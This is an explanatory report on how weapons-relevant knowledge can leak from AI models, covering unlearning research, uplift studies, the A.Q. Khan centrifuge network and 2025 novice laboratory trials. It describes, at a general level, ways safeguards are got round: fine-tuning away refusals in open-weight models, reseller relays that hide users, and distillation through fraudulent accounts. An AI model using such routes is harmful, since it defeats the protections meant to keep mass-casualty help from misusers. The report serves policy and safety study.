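# Controlling the leakage of dangerous technical knowledge from AI models

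## What can leak from an AI model, and by which routes

A large language model is a computer program that produces text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Its developer trains it on an enormous amount of writing, including textbooks, journal articles, technical forums and much else that people put online. Because this text covers much of published science, the model can explain, combine and apply a good deal of biology, chemistry and physics. A small part of that knowledge would help someone build a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon. AI companies and governments try to keep that part away from people who would misuse it. They train models to decline certain questions, check who holds an account, and guard the models themselves or choose not to publish them.

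Dangerous technical knowledge here means information or worked-out guidance that would materially help someone cause mass casualties. Nearly all of it also has other uses. Biology especially is dual use, meaning the same knowledge serves both beneficial work and weapons. *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026), from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, gives the usual example of information that could be used for a weapon or a vaccine. A control based on topic will therefore also restrict vaccine researchers, while one based on intent has to infer that intent from a few lines of text.

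### Facts, plans and skills

The word "knowledge" covers at least three things here, and they differ a lot in how easily they travel.

Published facts leak most easily. Anyone can use a library to find out which diseases spread through the air or which chemicals an international treaty restricts, so a model that repeats such a fact saves its user a few minutes.

An assembled and corrected plan is much more useful than scattered facts. To produce one, somebody has to collect the facts, choose between contradictory versions, put the steps in order and find the mistakes. Unlike a search engine, a model might do some of this work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, in a passage that ASIS International quotes, identifies the danger as AI systems "combining and interpreting existing complex information on the Internet" and tailoring advice to a particular harmful purpose. Correction is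 the hard part, because a newcomer cannot tell a plan with a fatal error from one without.

Another kind of knowledge is hands-on skill, the main form of what scholars call tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice or from a teacher and find hard to put into words. Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, describes it as muscle memory and sense memory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) lists examples from the biology laboratory: manual dexterity, the handling of specialised equipment and the habit of keeping everything sterile.

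Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, extends the idea from individuals to teams. A team that has worked together for years has know-how that no member has alone, and much of it disappears when the team splits up. Her best example is the Soviet anthrax weapon, which was designed at a Russian institute. The institute sent extensive protocols and samples to a plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan. Even with these, the plant's professional staff could not produce the weapon until some of the designers came and worked beside them. Achieving production took five years, and adapting the protocol to local equipment and conditions took three years of experiments.

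### How a model holds what it has learned

Training adjusts billions of numbers, a little at a time, until the program predicts its training text well. These numbers are the model's weights, and anyone who holds the file containing them can run the model and alter it. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) collects research estimating that such models can store roughly 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per number. A model with a trillion numbers could therefore hold about 250 to 500 gigabytes of facts. Those facts are stored in the same numbers that produce the model's grammar and arithmetic, with no separate documents or index.

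A model's recall of a given fact depends heavily on a small number of components in its middle layers, according to the work that *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026) builds on. But Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, found that one fact can be stored in several places, depending on the kind of question. They took simple facts, such as a country's official language, and looked for the components that a model needed to answer one kind of question about them, such as open or multiple-choice questions. In one representative test, switching those components off cut accuracy on that kind of question by between 29% and 89%, while accuracy on the same fact in other kinds of question changed by at most 8%. If an engineer deletes a fact and checks the result only with multiple-choice questions, the model may still be able to recall it when asked in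 another way.

Models can also answer questions that no single document answers, partly by combining facts from many sources when someone asks, and partly by inferring unstated facts during training. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 (trained the finished model further on a smaller set of data) using distances between known cities and places with meaningless labels, such as "City 50337". No document in this data named the hidden places, and every known city was at least 2,000 kilometres from them. Afterwards the model could state that City 50337 was Paris and answer questions about its country and food.

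The experiment tested a possible weakness of censoring training data. Even if a developer removes every statement of a dangerous fact, hints may remain in harmless documents, and a model might piece them together. The researchers found the effect unreliable, especially in smaller models and for complicated patterns, and they left open how far it extends. A laboratory procedure scattered through thousands of papers would be much harder to infer than the identity of Paris from a very clean set of distances.

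All this makes deletion difficult. Unlearning means altering a trained model so that it no longer shows some piece of knowledge, but the result is often closer to hiding the knowledge than deleting it. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) reviews earlier studies that recovered supposedly deleted facts by rephrasing the question. In *Erase or Hide?* (2025), researchers applied unlearning methods to a small Llama model from Meta and then trained it further. In most cases the knowledge came back even when the further training was harmless.

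Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, argue that even after a clean deletion, a capable model may still rebuild the missing knowledge from the ordinary chemistry or biology around it. Removing that surrounding knowledge as well would sacrifice too much that is useful. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) judges that removing all high-school chemistry to block one dangerous inference would likely be overbroad.

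### The routes out

Most people use hosted models, which stay on the provider's servers, through an app or a programming interface (API). Knowledge can leave a hosted model through its answers, or if a copy of its weights leaks. The developer of an open-weight model releases the weights, so anyone may download them and run the model on their own machines.

- An answer to a user. Someone asks a chatbot how to make a toxin, and the reply explains it. Two controls act here: refusal training, which makes a model decline certain requests, and safety classifiers, separate detectors that read requests and answers and block those they judge dangerous.
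- An answer that a reseller relay passes on. The relay is an intermediary that forwards its customers' requests under accounts that hide who is asking. Anthropic found one that served more than a dozen unrelated customers, among them someone drafting a grant application for poxvirus research. Checks on identity and location act on this route, along with account bans.
- Distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the answers of another so that it acquires the other's abilities. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes three campaigns that collected Claude's answers through fraudulent accounts and proxy services. The provider can look for unusual volumes and patterns of requests and close the accounts.
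- Theft or leak of the weights. In 2023 the weights of LLaMA, which Meta had shared with approved researchers, turned up on a public file-sharing network. The control is custody, meaning who holds the file and how well they guard it.
- Open release. The Chinese company Moonshot AI publishes the weights of its Kimi models. Here the developer's controls have to act before publication: it can leave dangerous documents out of the training text (pretraining data filtering), try unlearning, or keep the weights back.

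The last two routes leave the provider with less control afterwards than the others do. A provider that discovers a weakness in a hosted model can repair it the same day and watch for people who exploit it. Once the weights are out, the provider's classifiers and account checks no longer apply, because they run on its own servers. Refusal training is part of the weights, but fine-tuning can undo it. Steph Guerra, who leads work on AI and biotechnology at the research institute RAND, and her team tested several open-weight models and found removing their safeguards "pretty trivial and low-cost". The abilities of these models were quite comparable to those of the leading models.

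Filtering the training text looks attractive by comparison, because nobody can reactivate knowledge a model never learned, but it also has limits. *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, lists two: it is hard to remove everything dangerous without harming the model's useful knowledge of biology, and dangerous abilities can emerge from combinations of harmless documents.

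### Uplift, and the claim that it is all on the internet anyway

None of this establishes that a leak would matter. For that the field uses the idea of uplift: how much better a person does at a harmful task with a model than with the other resources available. In its simplest form it is a subtraction,

uplift = (share who succeed with the model) − (share who succeed with the internet alone).

If 30 people in 100 complete a task with a model and 28 in 100 complete it with a search engine, the model's uplift is two percentage points, even if its answers look alarming. Success rates can also miss some uplift. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes uplift as a decrease in the expertise, time or resources that a task demands, and a model might save someone a year without changing whether they eventually succeed.

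People often object to restrictions on models because the information is on the internet anyway. They are claiming that a model adds almost nothing to what someone could do without it. This is very probably right for a fact in print, but it may be wrong for a plan even when every piece of information in it is public, because the sorting and correcting are not on the internet. Settling the question requires testing people with and without the model and comparing the results. It isn't enough to find the information online or to show that a model gave a frightening answer.

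*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), a study for Amazon, measured how much models help people plan chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks. People with a little relevant education wrote attack plans, some with a search engine and some with a model, while another group planned without the model and then revised with it. Experts graded the plans without knowing which group had written them. By one measure, model-assisted plans reached the level of expert instruction in all the fields, but the study confirmed uplift only for radiological weapons, which harm through radiation or radioactive contamination. An evaluation of the answers alone would have raised concern far more widely. A high grade for a plan also doesn't show that its writer could build the weapon, and when Hong and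 colleagues tested novices in a real laboratory, they found no significant difference between those with and without a model in how many finished the work.

The choice of baseline can change what a study measures. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compared novices who used a model called Beam with novices who used Kimi K3. This comparison measures what Beam adds when Kimi K3 is already available, which is useful to know before a release, but it doesn't measure what either model adds to a search engine. The Kimi group averaged 6.6 on the graders' scale and the Beam group 0.4, but we can conclude little from the gap because there were only 20 participants and one large outlier. Experts consulted by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) see a more basic problem than sample size. They think the baseline itself is hard to establish because biological data are uncertain, conditions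 vary from place to place, and tacit knowledge is hard to measure.

### Whether restriction is worth it

Because the measurements are so limited, informed people disagree about how much to restrict. One camp holds that restrictions improve safety, or at least delay the danger. The Belfer Center at Harvard sees the most immediate risk in models helping inexperienced people search the literature, work through procedures and fix problems, which replaces some knowledge that used to take decades of experience. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, go further and argue that safety assessments rely too heavily on the assumption that tacit knowledge is a barrier. They point to a Norwegian extremist who carried out complex chemistry to make an explosive, and they report that three models from 2024 gave accurate guidance on a demanding virology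 task. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that restrictions can delay the danger only for a limited time, because as training gets cheaper, other developers may build equally capable models with no safeguards.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley disagrees. She writes that since the 1980s commentators have claimed that one technology after another would put biological weapons within reach of amateurs, while the real obstacles remained skill, organisation and the work of fitting many stages together. Users without training cannot tell good advice from bad, and even perfect instructions do not give them the skill to carry out the work. She would focus on export controls and on inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons. In her view, restrictions based on worst cases risk holding back medicine and industry for little benefit. Filters that catch dangerous questions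 also block legitimate ones, a problem the field calls over-refusal.

The two sides rely on different kinds of evidence, and neither kind fully supports the conclusion drawn from it. Brent and McKelvey assessed what models wrote, not whether a reader could use it in a laboratory, and evidence about explosives may not apply to living organisms. The Soviet cases concern states that wanted weapons in quantity, at a time when no one could consult an AI model each time a step failed. The effect of a restriction also depends on whom it is meant to stop. Guerra, who favours safeguards, calls getting information out of a model one small step on a long path to an attack. She thinks safeguards might stop a lone actor but would not slow a sophisticated state with a weapons programme.

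## How centrifuge designs spread through the Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, copied secret designs for uranium centrifuges in the Netherlands in the 1970s, built Pakistan's enrichment programme on them and later sold them abroad. *Affaire Tinner* (2009), a report by the Délégation des Commissions de gestion, the Swiss parliamentary committee that oversees the intelligence services, describes his network as the largest known case of private individuals spreading nuclear weapons technology. The network's customers were states with money and official laboratories, yet most of them still needed a decade or more.

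Natural uranium contains less than one per cent of uranium-235, the form that can sustain the chain reaction in a bomb. A gas centrifuge raises that share by spinning a uranium gas so fast that the slightly heavier atoms drift outwards. One machine raises it only slightly, so a plant links hundreds or thousands of them in groups called cascades. The same machines can make fuel for power stations or, if the operators keep enriching, material for weapons.

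### Amsterdam and Almelo

Khan had studied in West Berlin, Delft and Leuven before he joined FDO, an engineering laboratory in Amsterdam, in 1972. FDO was a subcontractor of the Dutch partner in Urenco, the consortium that Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany had founded to enrich uranium for power stations. His security clearance covered only the less sensitive material, but nobody enforced that limit. He was visiting the enrichment plant at Almelo soon after he started, and in late 1974 he spent about two weeks there translating German documents on a newer centrifuge. He was a convenient translator because he read German and understood the engineering.

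India had tested a nuclear device in May of that year, and Khan had written to Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, to offer his help. Frits Veerman, a colleague at FDO, saw classified drawings at Khan's home and warned his superiors, who did not act. By October 1975, suspicion was strong enough that FDO moved Khan away from centrifuge work. In December he went to Pakistan on leave and never returned to the job. He had details of two centrifuge models and, probably just as useful, the names of the firms that sold Urenco its parts and materials.

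Ruud Lubbers, who was the Dutch economics minister at the time and later became prime minister, said in 2005 that the CIA had asked the Dutch not to arrest Khan because it wanted to watch him. If Lubbers remembered correctly, the authorities spotted the leak while they could still have detained Khan, but chose surveillance instead.

From Pakistan, Khan wrote to former colleagues asking for more technical information. A Dutch court convicted him over these letters in his absence in 1983, but an appeal court overturned the verdict in 1985 because he had not properly received the summons. The letters show that Khan still had questions he needed people to answer, even though he had spent more than three years inside the programme and had the designs.

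### What the buyers needed besides drawings

Pakistan got its centrifuges running with the help of many suppliers, most of them European (Délégation). One was the Tinner family, Swiss engineers who had been helping Khan since the mid-1970s (Swissinfo, *Lessons not yet learned in Tinner nuclear case*). The trade often exploited loopholes in export controls without being explicitly illegal (Fitzpatrick, 2007, *Understanding Clandestine Nuclear Procurement Networks*). Khan later claimed that his plant at Kahuta was producing weapon-grade uranium by 1982 (review in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists). Even by his own account, Khan took about six years, although he knew the machines at first hand and had government support and a list of the right suppliers.

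Khan and his suppliers then turned to selling. They offered centrifuge designs, finished machines, entire enrichment plants and eventually a weapon design.

Iran's contact with Khan began in the mid-1980s, and in 1987 Iran bought drawings and sample parts for the older of his two models. It received more drawings and components in the 1990s. Iran announced its first successful enrichment, on a small scale, in April 2006, nearly twenty years after the first purchase. Part of that delay was political, because Iran had suspended the work while it negotiated with Britain, France and Germany.

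North Korea already had a route to the bomb through reactor-produced plutonium when it turned to Khan for centrifuges. Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, wrote in his 2006 memoir that Khan had sent North Korea nearly two dozen. In November 2010, North Korean officials showed a visiting American scientist, Siegfried Hecker, a hall they said held 2,000 working machines. This suggests that North Korea took roughly a decade to get from samples to a plant, though outsiders don't know how much of the remaining technology it bought elsewhere or developed itself.

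More is known about Libya than about the network's other buyers, because it renounced its weapons programme in December 2003 and opened its sites to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. The agency set out the history in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008), but much of it still depends on what Libyan officials chose to disclose. According to the Arms Control Association's *Libya Adds New Pieces to Its Nuclear History*, the officials first said their dealings with the network began in 1995, and moved the date back by about a decade only after members of the network had given inspectors a different story. The IAEA described several parts of the history only as "not inconsistent" with its findings, a phrase it uses when it lacks the information to confirm a statement.

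Libya began its centrifuge work in the early 1980s with a foreign expert, who worked with its technicians until 1992 without producing an operating centrifuge. In January 1984 Khan met a senior Libyan official, explained what enrichment would require and offered to sell the technology. The Libyans declined because they thought they lacked the people and industry for it. They changed their minds after further meetings between 1989 and 1991. Under the new deal they received design documents and some components, but no complete machine, and they decided the information was not worth what they had paid. A scientific committee started to evaluate the drawings in February 1991. After the United Nations imposed an embargo in 1992, much of the equipment Libya had ordered stayed in storage in Dubai. Iranian scientists saw it there and received some of it.

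Up to this point Libya had mostly bought documents and advice, and it had nothing that worked. In 1997 the network delivered 20 assembled centrifuges and components for another 200. Even so, Libya's engineers did not complete a successful test of one machine until October 2000. They then began installing cascades of 9, 19 and 64 centrifuges, but had finished none of them by April 2002, when officials moved the equipment elsewhere for security reasons.

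Libya was also buying a whole plant. It ordered 5,000 machines of the newer model, then raised the order to 10,000, along with the piping, vacuum equipment and drive systems to run them. Large quantities of components began arriving in December 2002, but none of the rotating parts ever came. The rotor is the hardest part of a centrifuge to make because it has to survive extreme speeds, and governments control exports of the special materials it requires. Libya had acquired a precision machine workshop through the network to support the programme. It had discussed buying twenty tonnes of the uranium gas that centrifuges process, but it had only about two tonnes and could not make more itself.

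Libya said it never put nuclear material into a centrifuge, and the IAEA found no reason to doubt this. It lacked rotors for the new machines, a supply of gas, and engineers experienced in running many machines together. Its leaders abandoned the programme before solving any of these problems, so nobody can know which would have delayed it longest. Pakistan, Iran and North Korea all overcame the same problems, and Libya might have done so too with another ten years.

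Libya's purchases of documents on other nuclear technology produced even less. In the 1980s an intermediary supplied two boxes of microfiches with designs for four facilities, including one for separating plutonium. Professional engineers had drawn up the designs in 1986 without knowing who the client was. The drawings were very detailed but left out the core and most sensitive parts of each project, and the numbering of the boxes suggested that others were missing. Inspectors found no sign that Libya had built anything from the designs.

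### The seizure at Taranto

The IAEA found that Libya had obtained the centrifuge know-how from one source, while intermediaries subcontracted the manufacturing and shipping to firms in other countries. It listed 13 countries involved, including Switzerland, Germany, Turkey, Malaysia, Japan and South Africa. A set of drawings can change hands in one meeting, but supplying the hardware for 10,000 centrifuges takes factories, invoices, freight and customs papers, and somebody may notice the trade at any of these points.

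Western intelligence services noticed, but late. On 21 June 2003, according to a Swiss minister's letter that the Délégation cites, six American agents searched the Tinners' home in Switzerland, copied all the electronic data they found and persuaded Marco Tinner to cooperate. His brother Urs was by then working with a Malaysian company that made centrifuge components for Libya. On 4 October 2003 the authorities in the Italian port of Taranto seized a consignment of such components from the *BBC China*, a German-owned ship bound for Libya. Libya announced on 19 December that it was giving up its weapons programme.

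The seizure must have strengthened the American and British position, since Libya could not explain it away, but it may not explain Libya's decision. The Délégation notes that Libya had already been negotiating with both governments for several years. The interception also came ten months after the large deliveries of components had begun. By the time Pakistan moved against Khan, the network had been active for almost two decades, and its other two customers had received what they needed to get started.

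Khan confessed in early 2004, and Pakistan put him under house arrest. He later withdrew the confession and claimed that the government had forced him to make it. Crail recounts in *Swiss Destroy Key A.Q. Khan Evidence* that Pakistan refused to let the IAEA question him. Investigators therefore had to find out from his customers and associates what he had sold and to whom.

### The Tinner files

Swiss police searched the Tinners' home in November 2004 and seized a large amount of paper and data. The former weapons inspector David Albright reports in *Swiss Smugglers Had Advanced Nuclear Weapons Designs* (2008) that the computer files alone came to more than 1,000 megabytes, much of it hard to decrypt. In spring 2006, IAEA experts called in by the prosecutors found plans for nuclear weapons among the material. Witnesses said the plans ran to 200 to 220 pages.

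This was the second such discovery, after Libya handed over a weapon design that it had received from the network in late 2001 or early 2002. According to Albright, that design was for a 1960s Chinese warhead, and Pakistan had obtained it in the early 1980s. The Swiss files included designs for smaller, more advanced weapons. American officials told the Swiss that Khan had had plans from Pakistan's programme digitised and that the Tinners had brought copies into Switzerland. Khan denied supplying the plans in an interview reported in Swissinfo's *Pakistani nuclear expert denies supplying plans*, and Pakistan's foreign ministry insisted that no foreigner had access to its designs.

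The Swiss had trouble securing the seized data from the start. In October 2006, almost two years after the first search, a government working group realised that the originals were still at the Tinners' home. The police went back for them on 27 October. The United States wanted the weapon plans moved to a state that may legally possess nuclear weapons, and offered to store them itself and give Swiss prosecutors access. The Swiss government never seriously considered this. On 14 November 2007 it ordered the destruction of everything that investigators had seized in the case, including the large part that had nothing to do with weapon designs.

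Officials had carried out the order by early 2008, with the IAEA observing. The Swiss president, Pascal Couchepin, announced the destruction that May and said the government wanted to keep the files from terrorists. The government also argued that the Non-Proliferation Treaty barred Switzerland, as a state without nuclear weapons, from keeping such plans. A diplomat who knew the investigation doubted this account, telling Crail that if the Swiss could protect billions in numbered bank accounts, "they can guard a few CDs". The diplomat suspected them of hiding the Tinners' work for Western intelligence. The Délégation judged the destruction disproportionate because the government had waited sixteen months to examine the risk that the plans posed, there had been no serious security alert in that time, and it could have stored them more safely.

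The destruction was also incomplete. On 16 December 2008 a prosecutor found 39 forgotten binders in his own office's archive, containing a copy of the police report on the case and its annexes, including weapon plans. The police had made this copy in spring 2006 to save the prosecutors photocopying, and staff had put it in the archive for lack of space. Other copies had reached the courts during the Tinners' appeals, and the officials who collected the files for destruction missed those too. In their *Jahresbericht 2009* (2010), the parliament's supervisory committees, the Geschäftsprüfungskommissionen, blame the official in charge for not systematically checking where copies had been made, passed on and stored.

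The IAEA advised in June 2009 that Switzerland should limit access to the plans to people who strictly needed them, and that destroying them would be safest once the prosecution had finished with them. Two weeks later the government decided to destroy the 103 pages of weapon plans and leave placeholders in the file for the courts, but it waited until the verdicts were final. The justice ministry (Département fédéral de justice et police) announced in *Après l'entrée en force des jugements Tinner* (2013) that it had destroyed 58 pages about making weapons, and did not explain why the number was lower than 103.

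One well-organised state had made these copies for itself, knew who had made them and kept them in locked rooms, yet getting rid of them took more than five years. Nobody could do the same for the copies held elsewhere. Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, said in 2006 that designs for both centrifuges and weapons would fit on a single CD-ROM. In August of that year, Switzerland's acting attorney general warned the justice minister that the Tinners might have hidden copies at home or abroad, and the family refused to tell investigators where the designs were. Investigators reportedly found the same design on computers in Bangkok and several other cities. A senior IAEA official told Albright that others were bound to have received the digitised plans.

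The American agents who copied the Tinners' data in 2003 may have taken the designs without realising it. Albright believes the family never mentioned the designs to the CIA, and the United States started asking Switzerland for the files only in 2006, after the IAEA told it about them.

A missing centrifuge can be noticed in a store or on a shipping list, but copying a design file removes nothing and may leave no record that a third party could later inspect. Investigators could therefore count only the copies they found. To learn about any others, they had to question people who had strong reasons to keep quiet.

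### How much a design is worth without its designers

Whether a stray copy matters depends on what its holder can do with it. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi made the best-known argument that the holder might not be able to do much. They drew on the history of weapons programmes and on designers' recollections. They argued that equations and computer programs describe a nuclear explosion only approximately, so a designer has to judge which results to trust and which design changes are safe. Designers acquire this judgement over years, from experienced colleagues and from comparing predictions with tests.

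MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if all weapons design stopped and the last designers retired without training successors, the world would have uninvented nuclear weapons in an important though qualified sense, even if the documents remained in the archives. A later programme would have to reinvent much of what its predecessors knew. They thought a ban on nuclear tests could also erode designers' skill, though more slowly.

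The early Soviet and British bomb programmes give them some support. The Soviet Union received a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs in 1945 but tested its own version only in 1949. Several British scientists had worked on the American bomb, yet Britain did not test its own until 1952. But both countries also had to produce the plutonium, which meant building reactors and finding uranium to run them, so it is hard to say how much of that time was due to a shortage of design skill.

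The Nth Country Experiment suggests the opposite. In 1964 the weapons laboratory at Livermore in California set out to learn whether another country, the "Nth", could design a bomb without access to secrets. It hired young physicists with recent doctorates and no background in weapons, and restricted them to published literature. Three worked on the project in total, usually two at a time. When they wanted the result of an experiment, they described it in writing and specialists at the laboratory told them what would have happened. They finished in 1967, after about three person-years of work, and the laboratory judged the design credible.

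This is strong evidence against the idea that design knowledge passes only from master to apprentice, but weaker evidence about what a real country could do. The specialists' answers replaced a testing programme and gave the designers the kind of feedback that MacKenzie and Spinardi think designers learn from. A real team would have had to build each experiment, get it to work and interpret a messy result. Nobody built the Livermore device, so its designers never had to machine a part or obtain the plutonium. The two works are compatible if a few good physicists can reach a plausible first design on paper, but a programme needs much more skill and hardware to turn that design into a weapon its owners would rely on.

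Libya might have been a test of this, because it held a nearly complete set of blueprints and manuals for a warhead, but it told inspectors that it had never begun to work with them. The IAEA found no sign that it had, and judged that the country's institutes and workshops could not have designed or made the components anyway. The designs from the Tinners' computers would have been more useful to a state with a more advanced weapons program. Albright names Iran and North Korea as the obvious customers, since both already had engineers struggling to make a warhead small enough for their missiles. It is still unknown whether either received the files.

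## The 2025 laboratory trial of chatbots and novices

Khan's customers had detailed drawings but still needed people who could tell them why a machine would not run. A chatbot might give a beginner in biology some of that help. In the summer of 2025, Hong and colleagues, most of them at the nonprofit Active Site in Cambridge, Massachusetts, tested this with 153 novices in a real laboratory, the largest public trial of its kind. Novices with a chatbot did no better at finishing the work than those without one, but so few people finished that a sizeable benefit remains possible.

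### How the trial worked

The tasks modelled reverse genetics, in which researchers make a virus from its known genetic sequence. Vaccine researchers use the technique, but it worries biosecurity specialists because a person who mastered it would not need a sample of a dangerous virus to make one. The participants worked only with low-risk materials, and the organisers kept the tasks biologically separate so that together they could not produce anything harmful.

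The researchers called three of the five tasks the core sequence: keeping human cells alive and growing, assembling pieces of DNA to a set design (molecular cloning), and using cells to produce a harmless virus that cannot copy itself. In the other two, novices practiced handling tiny volumes of liquid as a warm-up and measured RNA, the molecule that carries genetic instructions in many viruses.

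No participant had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Most were undergraduates and half were studying biological subjects, so they knew more about cells than the average person. They came to the laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, from late June to late August. Participants were randomly assigned to two groups. One group of 76 could use only the internet, while the other 77 could also use the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, such as o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. These models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial measured help that the public versions might have blocked.

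All participants had four hours of training in using chatbots before they were randomly assigned to groups. After that, they received only safety training. For each task, they were given a goal and an inventory of materials, some of them irrelevant, and had to find a method, choose what they needed and work out how to use the equipment. They could try each task as often as they liked.

Hong and colleagues pre-registered the trial, recording their question and methods in a public registry before it began. This stops researchers from measuring many outcomes and then presenting the most favorable one as the main result. The primary endpoint, which is the main outcome chosen in advance, was completion of all three core tasks, because someone who fails any one of them does not produce a virus.

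The researchers also blinded the assessment. Participants worked under pseudonyms such as "Wise Wolf", and two coordinators collected the samples and mixed those from both groups before the assessors saw them, so the assessors could not favour either group, even unconsciously. The participants knew whether they had a chatbot, because no design could have hidden this from them.

The researchers registered their full statistical plan only after the trial had started. They also lowered the threshold for success in virus production because participants had received too little material to reach the original one. They did both before learning who was in which group, so they could not have chosen the plan or the threshold to suit a result. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members sell the models, provided part of the funding but had no authority over the design.

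### The results

Four of the 77 people with access to models completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). If the models had no effect, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to the model group about three times in four (P = 0.759).

The separate tasks look better for the models.

| Task | Internet only (76 people) | Internet and models (77 people) |
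|---|---|---|
| Handling small volumes | 59 (78%) | 63 (82%) |
| Growing cells | 42 (55%) | 53 (69%) |
| Assembling DNA | 14 (18%) | 12 (16%) |
| Producing the virus | 9 (12%) | 14 (18%) |
| Measuring RNA | 5 (7%) | 8 (10%) |
| All three core tasks | 5 (6.6%) | 4 (5.2%) |

The model group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant by the usual standard. Cell growing came closest (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference on that task was significant, with 80% of the model group succeeding against 63% of the other group. However, testing several tasks makes it more likely that one will appear significant by chance, and the researchers did not correct for this. People with models also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner on average.

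Finishing a task is a crude measure when most people don't finish, so the researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people completed each one. The model group was ahead on 21 of them, all but the last step of DNA assembly. The steps follow from one another, so a group that starts better will tend to lead on later steps too, which makes this result weaker evidence than it would be if the steps were independent. Still, it suggests that chatbots helped people get started.

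### Why nine finishers cannot settle the question

Only nine people in the trial reached the primary endpoint, four with models and five without. If two more people with models had finished and two fewer without, the count would have been six against three, and the headline result would have been that chatbots double a novice's chances. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* also notes that one or two lucky participants could have changed the result.

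To complete the whole sequence, participants also had to succeed at DNA assembly and virus production, and most people failed each task. In the model group, 12 people succeeded at DNA assembly and 14 at virus production, but only four completed the whole sequence. In the internet group, 14 succeeded at DNA assembly and nine at virus production, and five completed the sequence. The result therefore depended heavily on whether the same few people happened to succeed at both tasks.

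If the true success rates were 5% without models and 10% with them, the model group would still do worse in about one in twelve trials of this size. The researchers' interval for the ratio between the two groups' success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models cutting the success rate to about a quarter or raising it to more than two and a half times. The researchers had planned for success rates of 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they observed, they would have had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

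Hong and colleagues also ran a Bayesian analysis, which combines evidence from all five tasks and allows for differences in participants' skill. They estimated that participants with models would succeed on a typical task of this kind at 1.42 times the rate of those without (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). For the core sequence, the estimate was 1.32 times (95% interval 0.69 to 2.35). They chose this analysis after seeing the low completion rates, so it deserves less weight than the endpoint they had chosen beforehand.

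The models probably helped novices a little, though they may not have helped at all, and they very probably did not greatly change what a novice could do. Even if the models multiplied the chance of completing the core sequence by 2.35, about 85% of the novices using them would still have failed to finish in the eight weeks. The organisers also supplied the laboratory, equipment and materials, which a person working alone would have to find.

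### Los Alamos and the red button

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, December 2025) describes a much smaller test run by a team at Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory. The team recruited ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Five could use the internet, and the other five could also use OpenAI's o1. They had three days to put a piece of DNA into harmless bacteria and make the bacteria produce proinsulin, which the body turns into insulin.

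On the first attempt, three of the five participants with the model completed all the steps, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt, four with the model and three without it had done so, and a chemical test found proinsulin in samples from three and two participants, respectively. A difference of one person is too small to estimate the size of an effect from. Specialists also helped participants who got stuck, which probably narrowed any gap between the groups.

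The team's observations are more useful than its scores. In preparatory sessions, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak, and it kept telling them to press a red button on machines that had no red button. The problem seemed to go away with o1, but users complained that its long, detailed answers slowed the work down. Romero-Severson and colleagues think such studies should concentrate on how people use a model and where they go wrong, since few will be large enough for a firm statistical result.

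### The same generation of models on a computer

Novices gained far more from models in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, a study done entirely on computers. Participants with little or no laboratory experience worked on eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Accuracy rose from about 5% with the internet alone to over 17% with models. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, and accuracy a little more than tripled.

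Novices with models beat experts who had only the internet on most of the question sets where the researchers could compare them. On a test of practical virology problems, the novices scored 28% and the experts 22%. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the comparison may overstate the novices' advantage. The models often scored higher alone than the novices using them did, which suggests that the novices overruled good answers or failed to ask for them.

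This study was also less rigorous than the laboratory trial. Ten people without a scientific background did most of the shorter problems, alternating in a fixed order between working with and without models. Another 47 people with a technical background were randomly assigned to one condition and usually did one longer task each. But people with models scored higher on seven of the eight sets. The exception was a long virology problem for which the organisers had given everyone the key scientific paper. Those without models scored 58% and those with them 53%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This fits the idea that much of a model's value lies in finding and sorting information, although the organisers had also mistakenly left out a required part of that problem's instructions.

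### Text and hands

Both studies used models from the same few months of 2025, and several models were the same in both, so differences in the models' abilities cannot explain much of the contrast. The tasks were different, however. A participant working on a computer can finish by submitting a correct answer, while one working in a laboratory has to carry the answer out with unfamiliar equipment, notice when something has gone wrong and often wait days to find out whether it worked. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single chatbot, presumably because videos show how a skilled person does the work.

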